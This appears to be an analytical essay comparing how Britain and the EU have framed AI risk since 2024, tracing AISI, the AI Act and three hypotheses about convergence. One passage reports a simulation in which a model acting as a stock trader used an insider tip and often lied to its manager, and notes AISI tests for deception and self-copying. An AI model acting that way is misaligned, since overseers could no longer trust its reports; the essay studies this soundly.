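# British and EU framing of AI risk after 2024: persistence or convergence

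## How Britain and the EU described AI risk up to the end of 2024

Britain and the European Union both made policy for advanced artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, but they described its dangers differently. British ministers, at least from the autumn of 2023, spoke mostly about catastrophe and national security, such as an AI model that helps someone build a weapon or one that its operators can no longer control. EU institutions spoke mostly about unsafe products and fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination when software sorts job applications. Policy on both sides has changed a good deal since then, and how much of the difference remains is an open question. The end of 2024 is a convenient starting point for answering it.

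### Terms

A government's framing of a risk is how it defines the problem, its causes, what is at stake and the remedy. Governments can frame the same event differently. Suppose a chatbot gives a novice working instructions for a cyberattack. One government may treat this as a security threat, blame malicious users and ask its own experts to test such models confidentially. Another may treat the chatbot as a defective product, blame the manufacturer and impose legal duties on manufacturers. Two governments can also agree on how to describe a risk but differ on which policy instrument to use and what their officials then do, or agree on one of those and differ on the rest.

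"Frontier AI" is the usual British term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies it to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as to narrower systems with dangerous abilities. The threshold for general-purpose models therefore changes as the technology advances.

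The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, covers much the same models through three definitions in *Article 3*. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can go into a variety of other products. Some of these models have "high-impact capabilities", which "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of this kind. This is very nearly the Bletchley wording. Systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public security, safety, health or society in general. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model into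 the products that other firms build on it.

Britain and the EU described which models mattered in similar terms, but differed more in describing why they mattered. EU legislators included the market and fundamental rights in their definition of the risk, while the Bletchley definition of the frontier includes neither.

### Britain: sector regulators first, then the frontier

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its general AI policy in a white paper (a formal statement of policy, not a bill) titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers declined to propose a new AI law or a new AI regulator. Existing regulators of medicines, finance, data protection and equality would instead apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and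 redress. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty later requiring regulators to have "due regard" to them, but said they might not do so if the principles worked well without it.

The British government refused to attach risk levels to whole sectors or technologies because it reasoned that risk depends on use. A chatbot that handles enquiries for an online clothing shop does not need the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless, even if the machinery belongs to critical infrastructure.

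Most of the dangers in the white paper were strikingly ordinary, given Britain's later reputation. Its six illustrative cases were deepfake pornography, an assistant that recommends a dangerous activity, biased loan offers, household devices that record family life, disinformation and cyberattacks. The white paper gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system at least as capable as people across most tasks) as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for a central government unit to monitor. The government thought it premature to regulate large language models, the technology behind chatbots, specifically. But it raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

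The emphasis on catastrophe came that autumn. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the EU, according to a UK government press release (2023). The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control", meaning a model not behaving as its makers intended. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They proposed shared scientific evidence, safety testing and national policies, but took on no binding duties.

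On the second day, a smaller group of governments, the EU and the heads of leading AI companies went further and backed testing frontier models both before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, lists national security first among the risks to test for.

Britain's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute, AISI for short. Sunak had announced it on 26 October, as the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, and listed four areas for early tests:

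- abilities that help malicious people, for instance in cybercrime or in chemical and biological science
- effects on society, including privacy harms, biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a model's safeguards against determined attackers
- loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system

For the last of these, the institute would look for early signs such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself without help.

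The government described the AI Safety Institute (AISI) as "not a regulator". Its tests had no pass mark, and it took no responsibility for decisions about release. It also had no legal right to see any model. The leading companies had promised "priority access" to its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government could say only that it would seek the same for AISI. The arrangement still produced work quickly. Early in 2024 AISI reported that it had begun to test advanced systems before their release. In February the AI Safety Institute (2024) also published some of the research behind its summit demonstrations. Between 2021 and 2023, the accuracy of language models on a set of 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60%. In a simulation by the research group Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader used an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often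 lied about it to its manager. AISI added that a single demonstration of this kind does not show how likely such behaviour is in the real world.

At the end of 2024, none of this was based on an AI-specific statute, although Labour, in office since July, had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models.

### The EU: product law with rights inside it

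*Article 1* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, states that the Act aims to "improve the functioning of the internal market" and encourage trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) in the Council of the European Union's adopted text add that AI should be "a human-centric technology".

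Much of the EU's AI Act uses the same procedures as EU safety law for products such as toys and lifts. A manufacturer puts the product through a conformity assessment and adds the CE mark, and market surveillance authorities can act if it proves dangerous. EU legislators applied these procedures to fundamental rights as well. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes deaths, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the obligations that protect fundamental rights.

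The Act sorts AI systems into tiers by use. The top tier consists of prohibited practices such as social scoring, in which an authority or company grades people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it. The next tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that selects job candidates or decides who gets credit. Their providers must meet safety requirements before selling them and register them in an EU database. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that public authorities must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using such a system, as must anyone who uses one to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. Systems in the third tier face only transparency duties. For instance, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems face no specific duties.

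General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no single use, and the Commission's original proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for them. The rules were added while the Council and the Parliament negotiated the text. European Sources Online dates the Council's position to December 2022, the Parliament's to June 2023 and their informal agreement to December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley. Unlike the tiers, the obligations in the added chapter attach "to the model itself", however it is later used, as the European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act left the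 detail to a voluntary code of practice, which was still in draft at the end of 2024.

Because capability is hard to measure in advance, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in when determining which models carry systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In early 2025 the Commission put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology changes, and it can designate models below it on other grounds, such as the number of users. The EU concept therefore goes beyond the British one, since a widely used model can count as a systemic risk without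 being at the frontier.

*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act lists a mix of risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. As the Commission points out, it also covers easier access to chemical and biological weapons and unintended loss of control over autonomous models. The list includes all the catastrophic risks raised at Bletchley, but a British minister of the time would probably have thought it too long.

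Several months before the Act became law, the Commission set up the AI Office to supervise these models. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the directorate-general for digital policy. The office's tasks include building methods to evaluate models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible infringements. It must also promote AI that adds to the EU's competitiveness and growth.

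The AI Office was a supervisor backed by statute, whereas AISI had no powers. At the end of 2024, however, AISI was already testing unreleased models, while the AI Office had no model obligations to enforce yet. The Act's first prohibitions took effect only in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025.

### Where the two already overlapped

The British and EU framings overlapped. The EU itself signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands. The declaration, which the UK government published, has a long passage on AI in everyday life, from housing to the courts, in which the signatories say it is urgent to address fairness, bias, privacy and human rights. They also agreed that countries could classify risks according to their own legal frameworks, which left room for the EU's risk tiers.

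British regulators had been dealing with rights for years. The UK government noted in the white paper that a discriminatory decision by an AI system may break the Equality Act 2010, and that data protection law requires anyone who processes personal data with AI to do so fairly. In 2021, the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, issued guidance on how to explain AI decisions to the people they affect. A rejected job applicant therefore had some legal protection against a biased program, even though Britain had no AI Act. The protection was weaker than in the EU scheme, because the white paper created no new rights or routes to redress, and the government conceded that the existing rules might leave gaps.

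Even the AI Safety Institute (AISI) studied bias, and it published this work alongside its research on cyberattacks and autonomous agents. In one experiment, its researchers asked a language model to recommend careers to invented teenagers. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomacy 93% of the time. This fell to 13% when the parents were less affluent, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

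Britain and the EU also both had economic ambitions for AI. Growth was the first objective in the British white paper, and ministers wanted Britain to be an "AI superpower". The EU's AI Act opens with the internal market and the promotion of AI. Talk of competitiveness after 2024 is therefore weak evidence that either side changed, unless there is evidence that it displaced something else.

### The two framings at the end of 2024

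The comparison below gives each side's main emphasis, focusing on frontier models for Britain and on the AI Act as a whole for the EU. The two sides differed most on how to address the risks.

| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Severe harm from the most capable models; everyday harms are a matter for existing regulators | Unsafe or rights-infringing AI on the market, with systemic risk from the most advanced models as a later addition |
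| Cause | Malicious users, and models that their makers do not fully understand or control | Sensitive uses without adequate safeguards; for general-purpose models, high capability and wide reach |
| Value at stake | National security and public safety | Health, safety, fundamental rights and a working single market |
| Remedy | State testing with voluntary access, plus non-binding principles for regulators | Binding duties on companies, under the supervision of the AI Office and national authorities |

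## Three answers: lasting difference, convergence, or a shared move towards security

This difference may have developed in three ways since 2024. The first is persistence, in which the British and EU framings remain different in kind. The second is convergence, in which they move closer to each other. The third is parallel movement, in which both move towards a new position built on security and competitiveness, and any narrowing between them is a by-product.

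Few people who hold these views use the labels. Most were answering a narrower question, such as whether Britain should pass an AI law or whether two agencies should share their tests, and several gave arguments for more than one of the three answers.

### Persistence

British ministers and the lawyers who advise companies commonly hold that the difference between British and EU framing persists. The most detailed account of the British side is *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It describes a "distinctive path", less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the American one.

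The case for lasting difference argues that law and voluntary testing rest on different ideas of what is at stake. On this view, the EU imposes duties to keep unsafe or rights-infringing products off its market, whereas Britain tests models by agreement to get early warning of dangerous abilities. Keir Starmer, Labour's prime minister from July 2024, wrote in January 2025 that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". In evidence on the UK Parliament website, a government witness similarly put public-sector expertise, especially at AISI, ahead of regulation and doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit the technology.

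The next premise is that institutions reproduce the ideas they began with. A body that tests for weapons knowledge and loss of control hires people who understand those dangers, and its findings keep ministers aware of them. AI Office officials work under a statute that includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk, so they can hardly drop the subject unless legislators change the law. Ritchie and colleagues trace the British preference for regulating uses of AI, through existing regulators, back to 2018. Labour has largely kept this approach, and a government speaker told the House of Lords in June 2026 that most AI systems need regulation at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The EU was already calling safeguards for fundamental rights vital in 2018.

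But the same history is also partly evidence against the premise. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and concentrated on bias, privacy and the dominance of a few large companies. Five years later Sunak's government hosted a summit on catastrophic AI risks. The government's account of the danger changed within months, although British institutions kept their preferred instrument throughout.

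Brexit is supposed to keep British and EU framings of AI risk apart. Oliver Dowden, a Conservative cabinet minister, wrote in 2021 that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Labour ministers have been friendlier to Brussels, but less so on AI regulation. When Starmer promised in May 2026 to put Britain "at the heart of Europe", City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* described months of resistance inside the technology department to closer alignment with EU AI rules. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, believed that a "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach gave Britain an edge over Brussels, and an unnamed official feared losing the "freedom to flex" between Brussels and Washington. From business, White's *The UK's AI regulation opportunity* recommends a British "third way" between loose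 American rules and tight EU ones. The law firm Skadden (2026) told companies to plan for "regulatory fragmentation, not convergence". But Skadden was describing the rules companies must follow, and governments that fear the same things can still write different rules.

The premise about what is at stake is the most open to challenge, because ministers tend to give other reasons for having no AI law. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued in December 2026 that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law and a shortage of energy and data centres already prevent anyone from building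 superintelligence in Britain. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour may have held back in 2024 because it feared losing American investment.

Most of these are reasons for a medium-sized market not to act alone, and none depends on a distinctive view of the danger. With a market the size of the EU's, British ministers might well have passed a law by now. In September 2026 the government even warned against assuming "that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

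It is uncertain how much an AI act would reduce Britain's access to AI models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Because Britain reached 7% without an AI act, the gap of four percentage points is a better guide to the effect of such a law than the EU's full 11%, and other EU rules may explain part of that gap.

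In reply, defenders of persistence can point to the binding powers the government did seek. In October 2026 it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On Smith's hostile reading, the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require developers to test their models, once an energy company or data centre relied on them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account, in which the government wants to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. On both accounts, British ministers framed binding rules around attacks on essential services, whereas the EU had framed them around products and rights. This supports the claim that British and EU framing still differ, but weakens the claim that their policy instruments do.

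### Convergence

Convergence appeals mostly to researchers who want London and Brussels to cooperate. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford, says AISI and the AI Office have "overlapping mandates". Both develop ways to evaluate general-purpose models and watch for unforeseen risks, but only the AI Office enforces rules.

The argument for convergence starts with the fact that the same few companies sell the same systems in London and Brussels, so officials in both places worry about the same capabilities. They also draw on the same science and, to some extent, the same people. Britain and the EU both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that followed from the Bletchley summit, and both take part in an international network of AI safety institutes. Two of the eight people who wrote the Oxford brief were involved in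 the EU's code of practice. If experts persuade both governments that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, both will probably add pathogens to their lists of risks.

AISI and the AI Office also differ in legal force. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* compares AISI, which has no power over companies, to a good fire alarm in a building without sprinklers. The AI Office had legal powers but at first no evaluations of its own. By March 2025 AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. They suggested that British tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help both the AI Office and companies trying to show that they comply with the AI Act. British findings would then have legal consequences in the EU that they do not have in Britain.

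The size of the EU market is a further reason to expect convergence. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, advised Labour weeks after the election that the EU's approach would affect many British firms anyway, so ministers should try to influence how Brussels applied its law. Ritchie and colleagues add that companies might leave Britain if it demanded things they were not already doing. They think a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape what companies and governments do elsewhere, is more likely than a London one. They recommend that British rules on safety, cybersecurity and transparency for frontier developers align with the EU's.

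Some opponents of regulation see the same trend and dislike it. A picture caption in Smith's article on the cyber bill says that Britain is "following in the EU's regulatory footsteps". UK in Changing Europe's *UK EU Divergence Tracker Q1 2026* (2026), a more neutral academic record of how British and EU rules compare, lists the investigations into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, under convergence.

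However, much of the support for convergence is advice, which does not show that anyone has converged. Thurnherr and colleagues and the Centre for European Reform mainly describe what the governments should do. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* likewise recommends the EU code as a source of lessons for other countries, but concedes that many of them are moving away from hard regulation.

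The argument is weakest where it infers shared framing from shared hazards. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that Britain may want different thresholds from the EU for some risks, and they describe the two sides' different dealings with Washington as political decisions, not scientific assessments. Even if biologists in London and Brussels agree exactly on how much a model helps in making a weapon, one government may warn the company privately while the other fines it.

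The best reply is that whoever designs a test must decide which abilities are worth measuring and which scores are alarming. If the AI Office borrows British tests, it adopts some of those decisions, and its officials may come to concentrate on the dangers that AISI measures well. This reply is weaker against the premise about legal force, because Britain could supply that force itself. Ritchie wants a separate British regulator to enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. That would bring British instruments closer to the EU's while making AISI less dependent on EU law.

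### Parallel movement

No writer clearly argues that Britain and the EU have moved towards security in parallel. Writers have argued that one or the other has done so, and anyone who believes it of both has to combine their arguments.

Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, argues that fear of falling behind the US and China has turned the Commission from regulation towards innovation. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed restrictive and inconsistent regulation for much of Europe's economic weakness. In February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told Europeans to ease their technology rules. The Commission then promised large sums for computing and dropped a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to prove their case. Csernatoni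 thinks this shift rests on a misdiagnosis, because scarce capital, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure hold Europe back more than regulation does.

In Britain, Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, commented on the renaming of AISI in February 2025. Khlaaf saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning its attention to defence and national security, and feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. The government also linked AI to economic growth. In June 2026, ministers told the Lords that a bill on regulating for growth would be good for AI. The bill included powers to let businesses try out new products under controlled conditions.

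If the two halves have a common cause, it is US pressure and competition for investment. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes negotiations in which Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules remain sticking points. The US has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, and American companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the original deal. The EU faces the same tariff threat and wants the same kind of investment. *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that France announced €109 billion of AI investment around the February 2025 summit and the EU €200 billion, while Britain was giving its regulators growth mandates and easing planning rules for data centres.

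Rearmament is the least well evidenced of these pressures. Khlaaf infers a turn to defence from one partnership and some company announcements, and Csernatoni mostly asks for clearer EU rules on AI with both civilian and military uses.

Governments usually invoke security to justify controls, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains how the goals of security and growth can combine. Once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, they see any rule that slows the leading companies as a threat to the country. The paper's evidence is submissions that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon made to the American government, so it is a guess that the argument works equally well in Britain and the EU.

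The weakest premise in the argument for parallel movement is that the changes had a common cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying claims about AI safety, notes that the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and that the summits that began at Bletchley went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It finds that each change had an independent cause, but that all of them moved away from treating pre-release checks for catastrophic risk as the main public concern. Supporters of parallel movement can cite this shared direction, but critics can reply that the causes were separate.

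The critics have other evidence too. Britain and the US both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but the Law Gazette observed that they apparently did so for opposite reasons. Britain complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance, while the US gave no reasons, though Vance attacked regulation. In British policy, "security" mostly means protection from attackers who misuse a model, whereas in Csernatoni's account of the EU, much of it concerns reliance on foreign chips and cloud computing.

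American pressure can also increase support for regulation. After Washington blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable model in 2026, Ritchie cited this as a reason for Britain to have its own regulator, which would give it more bargaining power. *Regulate or stagnate*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), urges the EU to regulate despite American opposition, since companies benefit from common rules.

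Supporters of the parallel-movement view can answer that different motives may still produce the same result, provided that the new aims displace older ones. The liability directive is better evidence of this than any speech about growth, because the Commission gave up a proposed protection for individuals in the name of competitiveness. The nearest British counterpart is Labour's promise of binding rules for frontier developers, which ministers have postponed partly for fear of losing access to models. These cases are much stronger evidence of a shared shift towards competitiveness than of one towards security.

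*Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American turn from safety to "America First" and examines whether EU rules still spread abroad. Csernatoni warns that the EU's own deregulation could weaken this effect. If it does, EU law will put less pressure on Britain to converge just as the EU's rules become easier for British ministers to accept.

### What each answer predicts

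Hardly any of the people named above have said what would prove them wrong. Their premises still lead to different expectations on six matters.

| | Persistence | Convergence | Parallel movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard lists | Both include catastrophe, but the EU keeps rights and democracy on its list and Britain concentrates on national security | The lists become alike, down to the tests and thresholds | Both lists shrink towards cyberattacks, weapons and dependence on foreign suppliers |
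| Instruments | The EU enforces legal duties; Britain relies on voluntary testing | Britain adds duties for developers, and the EU builds up its own testing | Both soften or delay duties and spend more on computing and defence |
| Reaction to a shared shock | Britain sends in technical and security experts; the EU opens legal inquiries | Both reach the same diagnosis and coordinate their response | Both treat the shock as a security threat and a reason to build more AI at home |
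| Rights | Central in the EU; a matter for existing regulators in Britain | The two give rights similar weight in frontier policy | Rights lose ground on both sides |
| Working ties | Officials exchange methods but decide separately | They run joint tests and recognise each other's results | Ties grow in cybersecurity and defence, with Washington's attitude setting the limits |
| New law | Britain passes none, or a narrow security law; the EU keeps the structure of its Act | Britain passes a frontier law that resembles the EU's | New laws relax rules for business and add security powers |

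Some of these outcomes would do little to show which answer is right. The British and EU hazard lists already overlapped in 2024, so another mention of biological weapons by both sides would fit all three answers. A narrow British law on cyberattacks would fit lasting difference and a shared move towards security about equally well.

The AI Office's handling of rights is a better test. If it presses a model provider over discrimination or damage to elections, that counts against the idea that the EU is moving towards security in parallel with Britain. If it only ever acts on cyberattacks and weapons, persistence becomes hard to defend. A shared shock is also informative, because Britain and the EU must respond to much the same facts at the same time, so differences in evidence cannot easily explain any difference in their reactions.

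### Real disagreements and verbal ones

Some of the disagreement is about words. Ritchie and colleagues call the British path distinctive, while Thurnherr and colleagues say the two agencies' mandates overlap. These claims are compatible because the first is mainly about how Britain regulates and the second is mainly about which tasks the agencies perform. In Skadden's advice, "convergence" means that a company could follow one set of rules in both places, a much stricter standard than agreement on the main hazards.

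The word "security" causes similar confusion. Someone who believes in persistence can treat AISI's new name as continuity, since national security came first among the risks at Bletchley and Ritchie and colleagues consider the institute's fundamental aims unchanged. Khlaaf treats the same episode as a turn towards defence. Settling the disagreement requires looking at what the institute tests and for whom.

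One substantive disagreement is about why Britain has no frontier law. If ministers see a different problem from the EU's, they will decline to copy its duties even when doing so carries little risk of losing models and investment. If they mainly fear that loss, they should be willing to legislate once other countries move too. The government of Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, may provide a test. It wants to agree common safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

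The persistence view also holds that the EU can spend heavily on AI and still protect rights as before, whereas the parallel view holds that the spending and the deregulation are part of one change of priorities that weakens the protection of rights.

The answers also differ on what would happen if American pressure eased. Shared science and common tests would continue to draw Britain and the EU together. But if the gap had narrowed because of tariffs, investment and the fear of losing access to models, it would probably stop narrowing and might widen again.

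## How to tell whether two governments' framings are converging

People who disagree about whether British and EU framing of AI risk still differs often cite the same documents but have different ideas of what would count as convergence. Communication scholars have worked out how to describe a frame, and political scientists have long argued over what it means for countries' policies to converge. Their tools need some adapting here because researchers who study convergence usually compare many countries at once, and Britain and the EU are only two cases.

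### What to look for in a text

Entman (1993) argued in *Framing* that to frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable or memorable. The four parts of a frame (problem, cause, what is at stake and remedy) correspond to his four functions, the third of which he called moral judgement. American news in the cold war, for instance, singled out foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and favoured support for the other side.

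People can agree on some of these functions and disagree on another. In Entman's account, American elites before the Gulf War of 1991 agreed on what the problem was, what had caused it and that it was wrong. They disagreed only on the remedy, with some wanting to go to war at once and others wanting to try sanctions first, and the news left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Anyone comparing British and EU texts should therefore record each function separately.

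What a framing omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22% chose it. The Bletchley definition of frontier AI likewise omits the market and fundamental rights, and a researcher who searched only for the words it shares with the EU's definitions would miss these omissions.

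Counting mentions can also mislead. Entman criticised coders who add up positive and negative statements as if they all carried equal weight. A hazard in the title of a policy paper is more prominent than one in an annex, and repetition adds prominence. But even a single obscure mention can stand out if it fits what readers already believe. A frame in a text may also fail to influence anyone, so comparing documents gives much better evidence of how governments present AI risk than of how the public sees it.

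### What can grow alike

Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, defines policy convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a set of jurisdictions over a given period. The definition applies whatever the cause, so two governments can converge without ever speaking to each other, or by giving in to the same foreign pressure. A shared British and EU move towards security would count as convergence as long as the gap between them shrank. A shrinking gap therefore cannot settle the dispute between convergence and parallel movement, which is largely about direction and cause.

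It also matters which characteristics are growing alike. In a scheme that goes back to Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, there are five candidates:

- goals, such as preventing AI-assisted attacks
- content, meaning what the rules and programmes contain
- instruments, such as a statute or a voluntary test
- outcomes, such as fewer dangerous models on the market
- style, meaning how officials make and apply policy, for instance by formal procedure or in private talks with companies

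Framing mostly concerns governments' goals and the reasons they give for them. In *Sport policy convergence*, Houlihan treats motives as a separate dimension because governments have funded elite athletes in similar ways for quite different reasons. East Germany wanted diplomatic recognition, Canada a stronger national identity, and Australia parity with a former imperial power. Britain and the EU could likewise test AI models in similar ways for different reasons.

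Knill also reports the political scientist Peter Hall's argument that ideas are harder to change than policy instruments, because ideas are embedded in policymakers' dominant beliefs. The exact settings of an instrument, such as the level of a tax, are easier to change than the instrument itself. If Hall is right, British and EU framing should converge only after their instruments and settings do. Britain fits this view poorly, because in 2023 ministers changed how they described the danger faster than they changed their instruments. Knill notes that other researchers also dispute Hall's ordering.

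### Four measures, but only two cases

Knill lists four ways to measure convergence, taken from a review by Heichel and colleagues. Two of them lose most of their meaning when there are only two cases.

| Measure | What counts as convergence | Use for Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Less spread among the countries | Useful: the spread is simply the gap between the two |
| Beta | Laggards catch up with leaders | Useful only where one side is clearly ahead, as in testing capacity |
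| Gamma | The countries' ranking changes | Nearly useless: the two can only swap places |
| Delta | Less distance to a model | Useful, even for one side alone, once someone has chosen the model |

Sigma convergence normally means a fall in the standard deviation. For two numbers a and b, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, |a − b| / 2, so it measures the same thing as the gap. Researchers often divide it by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, which here is |a − b| / (a + b). That is a bad choice for this comparison because it can make equal increases in both numbers look like strong convergence. Suppose Britain and the EU gave 20% and 10% of their text to security in one year, and 60% and 50% a few years later. The gap would be 10 percentage points both times, but the coefficient would fall from 0.33 to 0.09.

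Beta convergence needs a scale on which one side leads, such as testing capacity, where AISI led, or legal powers, where the AI Office led. Framing has no such scale, since a government that writes mostly about rights is not behind one that writes mostly about weapons. Gamma convergence measures changes in rank, which don't show whether the gap has narrowed. Britain could stay in first place for attention to security while the gap almost closed, or the EU could overtake Britain by so much that the gap grew.

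Delta convergence is the most useful of the four for detecting a shared move towards a third position. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger 2006) points out that it assumes agreement on which policies are better, which is often lacking. But a study of framing can use a reference text without judging it to be better, as long as both governments could plausibly be moving towards its position. An American strategy document could serve this purpose.

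Holzinger also describes a method of comparing countries in pairs, which suits two cases well. A pair scores one if both countries have a given policy and zero otherwise, and the researcher scores their instruments in the same way. Numerical settings score between zero and one, depending on how close they are. In a sample of many countries, comparing pairs stops a single outlier from distorting the result. For Britain and the EU, the main advantage is that the method scores the existence of a policy, the instrument and the setting separately.

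None of this shows the direction of change. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, combine the spread with the average. If the spread shrinks and the average stays the same, the countries have moved towards each other. If the spread stays the same and the average moves, they have made a "common movement in the same direction" without converging. Both can change at once. If the average of the British and EU framings shifted towards security, the two would have moved that way in parallel, whether or not the gap between them narrowed.

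Holzinger and Knill separate five causes of convergence: imposition by a more powerful outsider, harmonisation through international law, competition between regulators for business, communication across borders, and independent responses to the same problem, which they compare to people opening their umbrellas at the same time in a rainstorm. If AI Office staff adopt a British test after reading AISI's research, the cause is communication, which supports the claim that Britain and the EU are converging on each other. If both governments relax their rules because they fear losing AI companies, the cause is regulatory competition, which is evidence that they are moving in parallel. If a model's new hacking skills alarm both of them separately, their statements may become more alike without either influencing the other.

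### What published comparisons have found

No published study appears to have coded British and EU documents on AI risk with a single scheme over several years. The closest studies cover both sets of documents at one point in time, only one set, or a related subject.

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) qualitatively compares risk management in the EU, the US, Britain and China. It contrasts the four risk tiers of the EU's AI Act with Britain's reliance on guidance for each sector. This is a real difference in policy instruments, but a comparison at one point in time cannot show whether the two governments' framings are converging.

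*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a conclusion more favourable to convergence. It compares the AI Act with an American risk management framework and the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and finds similar risk outcomes under different terminology. However, it treats the scientific report as the British document. Britain sponsored the report, but an international group of scientists wrote it as a summary of research, and ministers may stress quite different parts of it.

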